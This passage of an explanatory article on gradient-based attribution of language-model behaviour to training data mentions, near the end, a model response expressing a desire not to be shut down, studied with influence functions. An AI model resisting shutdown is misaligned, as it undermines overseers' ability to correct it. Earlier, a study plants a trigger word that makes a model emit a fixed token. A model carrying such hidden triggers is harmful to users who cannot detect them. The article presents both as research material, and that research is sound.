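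| Transfer | Training on the article would improve the model's answer | A training step on the article, whose effect the dot product approximates |
| Cause | The model knows the year because it trained on the article | Training again without the article |

Training on this article might push the model towards the right answer even if the model would have known the answer without it, for example because fifty other articles also gave the year. If the article did teach the model the year, the model may now predict that part of the text so well that almost all of the article's remaining gradient comes from other words. The cosine could then be close to zero even though the model learned the year from the article.

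### From alignment to transfer

The one-step formula predicts that a candidate with a positive cosine lowers the target's loss. This holds only for a small enough step, and the limit depends on the cosine. Let $d$ be the distance that the step moves the weights, and $\kappa$ the curvature of the target's loss along the candidate's gradient. With one more term of the Taylor expansion, the change in the target's loss is

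$$-\,d\,\|g(z')\|\cos\phi + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa d^2.$$

If the curvature is positive, the step helps only when

$$d < \frac{2\,\|g(z')\|\cos\phi}{\kappa}.$$

If the target gradient has norm 5 and the curvature is 1, a step on a candidate with a cosine of 0.6 lowers the target's loss up to a distance of 6, but with a cosine of 0.02 it does so only up to 0.2. Most cosines in large models are small, so a slightly positive one is weak evidence about the effect of anything beyond a short step. Over a long run, both gradients also change as the model learns from the rest of the data.

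### High cosines

A high cosine between two inputs' gradients does not show which property of the inputs caused it. Xia and colleagues interpreted high cosines as a sign of shared reasoning skills. Kim and colleagues tested that interpretation by varying the task and the answer format separately. They took five sets of questions, including trivia, school mathematics and programming, and wrote the answers in seven formats, including true or false, four-option multiple choice, and JSON (a structured data format).

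The noise-corrected cosine between two sets' gradients was about 0.4 when the sets had different questions but the same type of format, and about zero when they had the same questions but different types of format. The pattern was the same in eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and at checkpoints throughout pretraining.

The training data that LESS selected shows a similar preference. For MMLU, letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selected data as in the pool. Worked-out answers were 2.4 times as common in the data selected for BBH, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in the data selected for TydiQA.

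Kim and colleagues don't dispute that LESS improves scores, and they accept that training on the right format often helps. So transfer can be real even if reasoning doesn't explain it. They did not train models on data with matched formats, so their results don't show how much of the improvement comes from format.

### Cosines near zero

The gradients of two inputs can have a cosine near zero because the inputs are unrelated, or because noise hides what they have in common. Word order can also matter. In a 2023 study of influence functions, Anthropic found that a training text's influence on a prompt fell to almost zero when key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the prompt. A text that names a country and then its capital might therefore have little influence on a prompt that names the capital and asks for the country.

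Opposing tokens can also cancel. *dattri-LLM* (2026), which describes a software library for attribution, writes a sequence's score as the sum of the contributions of its tokens. For the dot product with summed token losses, this is

$$g(z')\cdot g(z) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g(z')\cdot g_t.$$

Suppose the target's gradient is (1, 0). The first candidate has two tokens, each with gradient (0, 1), and the second has two tokens with gradients (3, 1) and (-3, 1). Both sequence gradients are (0, 2), so both have a cosine of zero with the target's. The first candidate is unrelated to the target, but the second could be an article that gives the wrong year for the bridge's opening and then corrects it, so that training on one token raises the target's loss and training on the other lowers it by the same amount.

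Zero is the right prediction for a step on the whole article because the two effects cancel, but the article still contains relevant text. Adding up the absolute values of the contributions reveals the cancellation, giving 0 for the unrelated candidate and 6 for the article. These contributions don't predict the effect of deleting a token because, as Yu and colleagues note in their work on attributing invented facts, the model's internal activity at each token also reflects the text before it.

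### Negative cosines

If the cosine between two inputs' gradients is negative, a small step on either input raises the loss on the other. Yu and colleagues introduced gradient surgery, which removes the opposing components when this happens between tasks. But they also point out that the sum of the tasks' gradients is still the right gradient for lowering their total loss.

For example, suppose two tasks have gradients (4, 0) and (-1, 1). A small step using their sum, (3, 1), lowers the total loss but improves the first task and worsens the second. Gradient surgery changes the gradients to (2, 2) and (0, 1). A small step using their sum, (2, 3), improves both tasks, although the total loss falls by 10% less at the same learning rate.

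With more than two tasks, the result depends on the order in which the method removes the conflicting components, and a random order is important for good results. For this reason, *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) suggests that removing them may not always be correct.

### Loss gradients and output gradients

Two gradients can point in opposite directions even when the network received the same input both times. Suppose a language model gives "blue" and "clear" a probability of one half each after "The sky is". One training text continues with "blue" and another with "clear". The errors at the logits are then exactly opposite, and so are the gradients in every layer, which gives the two token gradients a cosine of -1.

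These are loss gradients, so they depend on the right answer as well as the input. An output gradient is the gradient of the network's output itself, and it doesn't involve the right answer. For a network with a single output $f(x)$, a label $y$ and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(f(x)-y)^2$, the two are related by

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \big(f(x)-y\big)\,\nabla_\theta f(x).$$

The loss gradients of two examples have the same cosine as their output gradients if the network's output is too high for both or too low for both. If it is too high for one and too low for the other, the cosine changes sign. Two nearly identical photographs can therefore have opposed loss gradients just because their labels differ slightly.

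Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, use output gradients to define how similar two inputs are to a network. They ask how much the output for $x'$ changes when a training step changes the output for $x$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The step along the gradient that does this is

$$\delta\theta = \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_\theta f(x)}{\|\nabla_\theta f(x)\|^2},$$

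and it changes the output for $x'$ by

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')}{\|\nabla_\theta f(x)\|^2}.$$

If this is close to $\varepsilon$, the network can hardly change one output without changing the other. The measure isn't symmetric, so Charpiat and colleagues also use the cosine. They prove that, for a network with one output and an ordinary last layer, a cosine of exactly 1 implies the two outputs are equal. If the network also uses each weight only once, every internal unit that affects the output must have the same activity for both inputs. This doesn't carry over to networks that reuse their weights at many positions, as language models do, because their gradients add up contributions from all positions.

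Charpiat and colleagues became interested in the problem after training a network to align satellite images with maps of buildings. The training examples were badly aligned, but the median error fell from 18 pixels to 3.5 over repeated rounds of training and realignment. The researchers attribute the improvement to errors in similar examples averaging out. Once a network has learned everything but the noise in the labels, its loss gradients have essentially random signs. Comparing them then reveals little about how the network treats the images, a problem that output gradients don't have.

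For a network with many outputs, this similarity becomes a matrix with a row and a column for every output. That is impractical for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, so Charpiat and colleagues suggest a single number, such as the score of the correct label against all the others. In a language model this could be the log-odds of the correct token. But the gradient of that number lies on the same line as the token's loss gradient, so "blue" and "clear" would again have a cosine of -1. To tell whether the model treats two contexts alike, a researcher has to compare the gradients of the same output in both contexts, such as the logit of "blue".

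Output gradients are better for testing whether a network can distinguish two inputs, but loss gradients are necessary for determining what it would learn from them, because training depends on the error.

### Testing transfer by further training

Researchers can check a claim about transfer by training the model. Wei and colleagues trained a finished model further, leaving out one of 50 or 100 examples each time. They measured the loss on test examples, subtracted the average change that further training produced anyway, and averaged the results over 100 random orderings of the data. This shows how sensitive the finished model is to each example, not how much the example contributed to the original training.

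The researchers used small networks for four tabular datasets, an image classifier for CIFAR-10, and BERT, an early language model, for classifying the sentiment of sentences. The dot product generally agreed with the measured effects better than cosine similarity did. It was among the best methods at the start of further training, but its agreement declined as training continued. The main influence functions had steadier agreement, but it was never as high as the dot product's best. Agreement was much lower for images and text, and the researchers concede that in those cases the scores may not resemble the effects of further training at all.

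The one-step formula predicts the dot product's advantage over cosine, since an example with a larger gradient moves the weights further. This advantage seems to conflict with Chang and colleagues' search for the sources of facts, in which the texts chosen by cosine changed the model's answers more. But they looked for the top ten among millions of texts of very different lengths, so a few texts with extreme gradient norms could fill a list ranked by dot product, whereas Wei and colleagues scored a small random sample, mostly of inputs with a fixed size.

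Their results also show that a single intervention can be misleading. The gradient scores agreed better with further training when the researchers averaged over more orderings, and most of the improvement came from the first 10 or 20 orderings. If a researcher leaves out an example and retrains only once, the difference may come from the order of the data rather than the missing example.

### Facts with a known source

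To test whether a method finds causes, researchers need a behaviour whose source they already know. Yu and colleagues created one by teaching a model invented facts. When a single document taught each fact, TRAK recovered the right document about 90% of the time. When 50 documents taught each fact, TRAK's top 50 results included fewer than 10% of them.

One document about an invented rule for sorting objects ranked 1,499th out of 1,500 with ordinary cross-entropy gradients, and its highest-scoring tokens were the names of objects. It ranked 12th with gradients of the log-odds loss, which give confidently predicted tokens more weight, and its highest-scoring tokens were then the words that stated the outcome.

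When Yu and colleagues removed the largest number of top-ranked texts and retrained, accuracy on the facts fell by 8% if they had ranked the texts with TRAK's usual scores and by 40% if they had used log-odds. For the dot product, combining log-odds with each text's ten highest-scoring tokens increased the drop from 7% to 23%.

Gradient scores can find groups of texts on which a model's answers depend. But their success varies so much with how tokens are weighted that a low score for a whole document is weak evidence that the model learned nothing relevant from it.

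### A planted behaviour

Tracing a behaviour to the examples that taught it is harder in reinforcement learning because the model generates its own training examples. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to reply to the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", then tried to trace this behaviour to the responses that had reinforced it.

Ten supervised examples first introduced the association. The model then trained for 1,000 steps with GRPO. During the first 200 steps, a random half of its responses received a large bonus if they contained QZXBT. An attribution method should find the responses that received the bonus.

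Nautiyal had found in an earlier, similar setup that such responses mattered. Training without them reduced the share of test prompts that produced QZXBT by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of other responses made no difference. But the rewarded responses were only part of the cause. In one of these runs, about 65% of the prompts still produced QZXBT without them, because the supervised examples had already taught the association.

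The main experiment gave these results:

| Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rewarded responses found, best score that uses the target | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Share of rewarded responses found, gradient norm alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Share of rewarded responses found, random choice | 0.087 | 0.100 | 0.081 |
| Ranking of single responses by cosine (chance is 0.5) | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
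| Ranking of single responses by norm (chance is 0.5) | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |
| Cosine of the QZXBT token's gradient with a target taken in context | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Cosine of the QZXBT token's gradient with a target at the start of a reply | -0.03 | 0.00 | -0.11 |

Scores that used the target found rewarded responses at more than four times the rate of chance, but the norm-only control, which doesn't use the target, did better than all of them in two of the three runs.

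The control works because GRPO learns nothing from a question whose responses all receive the same reward. The bonus made rewards differ, so the steps with rewarded responses tended to have larger gradients, whatever those responses contained. The methods had mostly found the steps where the model learned anything. Among the early steps with a nonzero gradient, every method was within 0.03 of chance.

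The responses in each step shared a single gradient, so no method could distinguish them. Nautiyal therefore had the model write new responses at step 100, computed a gradient for each, and tested whether each method ranked a response with QZXBT above one without it.

By then, 82% to 93% of the responses contained QZXBT, so a response without it was improbable under the model. A response's average log-probability predicted whether it contained QZXBT at least as well as any gradient score. After a correction for this, ranking by cosine and ranking by norm each beat chance in two runs, but only one run was common to both. When Nautiyal sampled new responses from the model in run 2, the score for cosine fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is not clearly better than chance. A study with one run and one sample could have reached either conclusion.

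The gradient of the QZXBT token alone gave more consistent results. It aligned with the target in all three runs when the target came from places where the model had written QZXBT. When the target instead put QZXBT at the start of a reply, the cosine was close to zero in two runs and negative in the third. Both targets teach the model to produce the same token, so alignment also depends on the context.

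This is a small study by one author, using one model and one artificial trigger token. It gives good reason to include a norm-only control and to repeat the experiment, but it doesn't establish that token gradients can trace ordinary behaviours such as flattery, which can be spread across a whole response.

### A passage learned and then lost

A model can also learn something from an example and later forget it. Speck and Shepard (2026) measured this in *Learned, Then Lost* by training 32 copies of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model from scratch, using eight random seeds and four versions of the data. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 sequences in the batch with a 1,024-token text that included a 194-token passage.

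The passage described a real person, Jimmie Nicol, in one version and an invented person, Gizmo Harrington, in another. A third version used random characters, and the fourth left the batch unchanged. Models with the same seed had identical weights until that step, so any later difference between them came from the replacement.

The two prose passages changed the batch's gradient by nearly the same amount (norms within 0.14% of each other) and in similar directions (cosine 0.945). Much of the similarity in direction probably comes from the other 830 tokens in the sequence, which were the same in both versions. Random characters changed the gradient by about 10% more, but even that change had a cosine of 0.79 with the change from the passage about the invented person.

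The models learned different things despite the high cosine. Fifty steps later, Speck and Shepard compared models that had seen one prose passage with models that had seen the other. Each group had a lower loss on its own passage, by 0.039 for the passage about the invented person and 0.044 for the one about the real person, and the difference had the same sign for all eight seeds. Two vectors of equal norm with a cosine of 0.945 still differ by a third of that norm, and this was enough for the models to learn one passage rather than the other.

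By the end of training, neither advantage was distinguishable from zero. The evidence of forgetting is stronger for the passage about the invented person, because the experiment would very likely have detected the early advantage if it had persisted. For the passage about the real person, the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect at the end was 0.079, so it could have missed an advantage of 0.044.

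By contrast, the distance between the models' weights grew. Fifty steps after the replacement, models trained with and without it were barely apart, but by the end of training they were 44% as far apart as models trained from different seeds. The distance was almost the same whether the passage was prose or random characters. A small early change alters every later step, so the weights drift apart even if the model retains nothing from the passage. How far an example eventually moves the weights is therefore a poor measure of what the model learned from it.

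The experiment covers only one model size, one injection step and one pair of prose passages, and the researchers hadn't planned the analysis of what the models learned. Still, it shows that it matters when the models are tested. Someone who tested only the finished models might conclude that the passage had no effect, although the models had learned it from a single exposure.

### Do larger models learn more abstractly?

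Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) was an early attempt to use gradients to study what models learn. It compared the training texts that most influenced models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. For a response expressing a desire not to be shut down, the smallest model's top texts shared phrases with the response, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant, while the largest model's concerned survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs.

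Other examples followed the same pattern. For a mathematical word problem, the smallest model's top text shared only the word "clip" with it, while the largest model's explained the reasoning for a similar problem. When the researchers translated the shutdown example into Korean and Turkish, the influence of the original English texts on the translations grew with model size. Within each network, the top and bottom layers reflected detailed wording, and the middle layers broader themes.

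Kim and colleagues found that format outweighs content in models with up to 13 billion parameters, but this doesn't refute the trend towards abstraction that Anthropic found. As Kim and colleagues point out, Anthropic measured the influence of pretraining documents on text that a model had written, whereas they compared supervised fine-tuning examples. Anthropic also used influence functions instead of plain cosines. But researchers can't assume that the trend extends to the cosines they use to select fine-tuning data.

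The evidence for the trend is that the top texts are plausible explanations. Anthropic did not confirm them by retraining, which it considered too expensive. Hanawa and colleagues also tested for plausible matches, and Xia and colleagues illustrated their claim about reasoning skills with selected examples. Plausible matches can mislead when format and content usually occur together. Kim and colleagues cite a case in which the training examples whose gradients matched harmful data were lists, bullet points and mathematics questions.

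Researchers could test the shutdown example directly by retraining the model twice, once without the top-ranked texts and once without the same number of other texts on the same themes. If the desire to avoid shutdown weakened only in the first run, the influence scores would have identified something that a search by theme could not.
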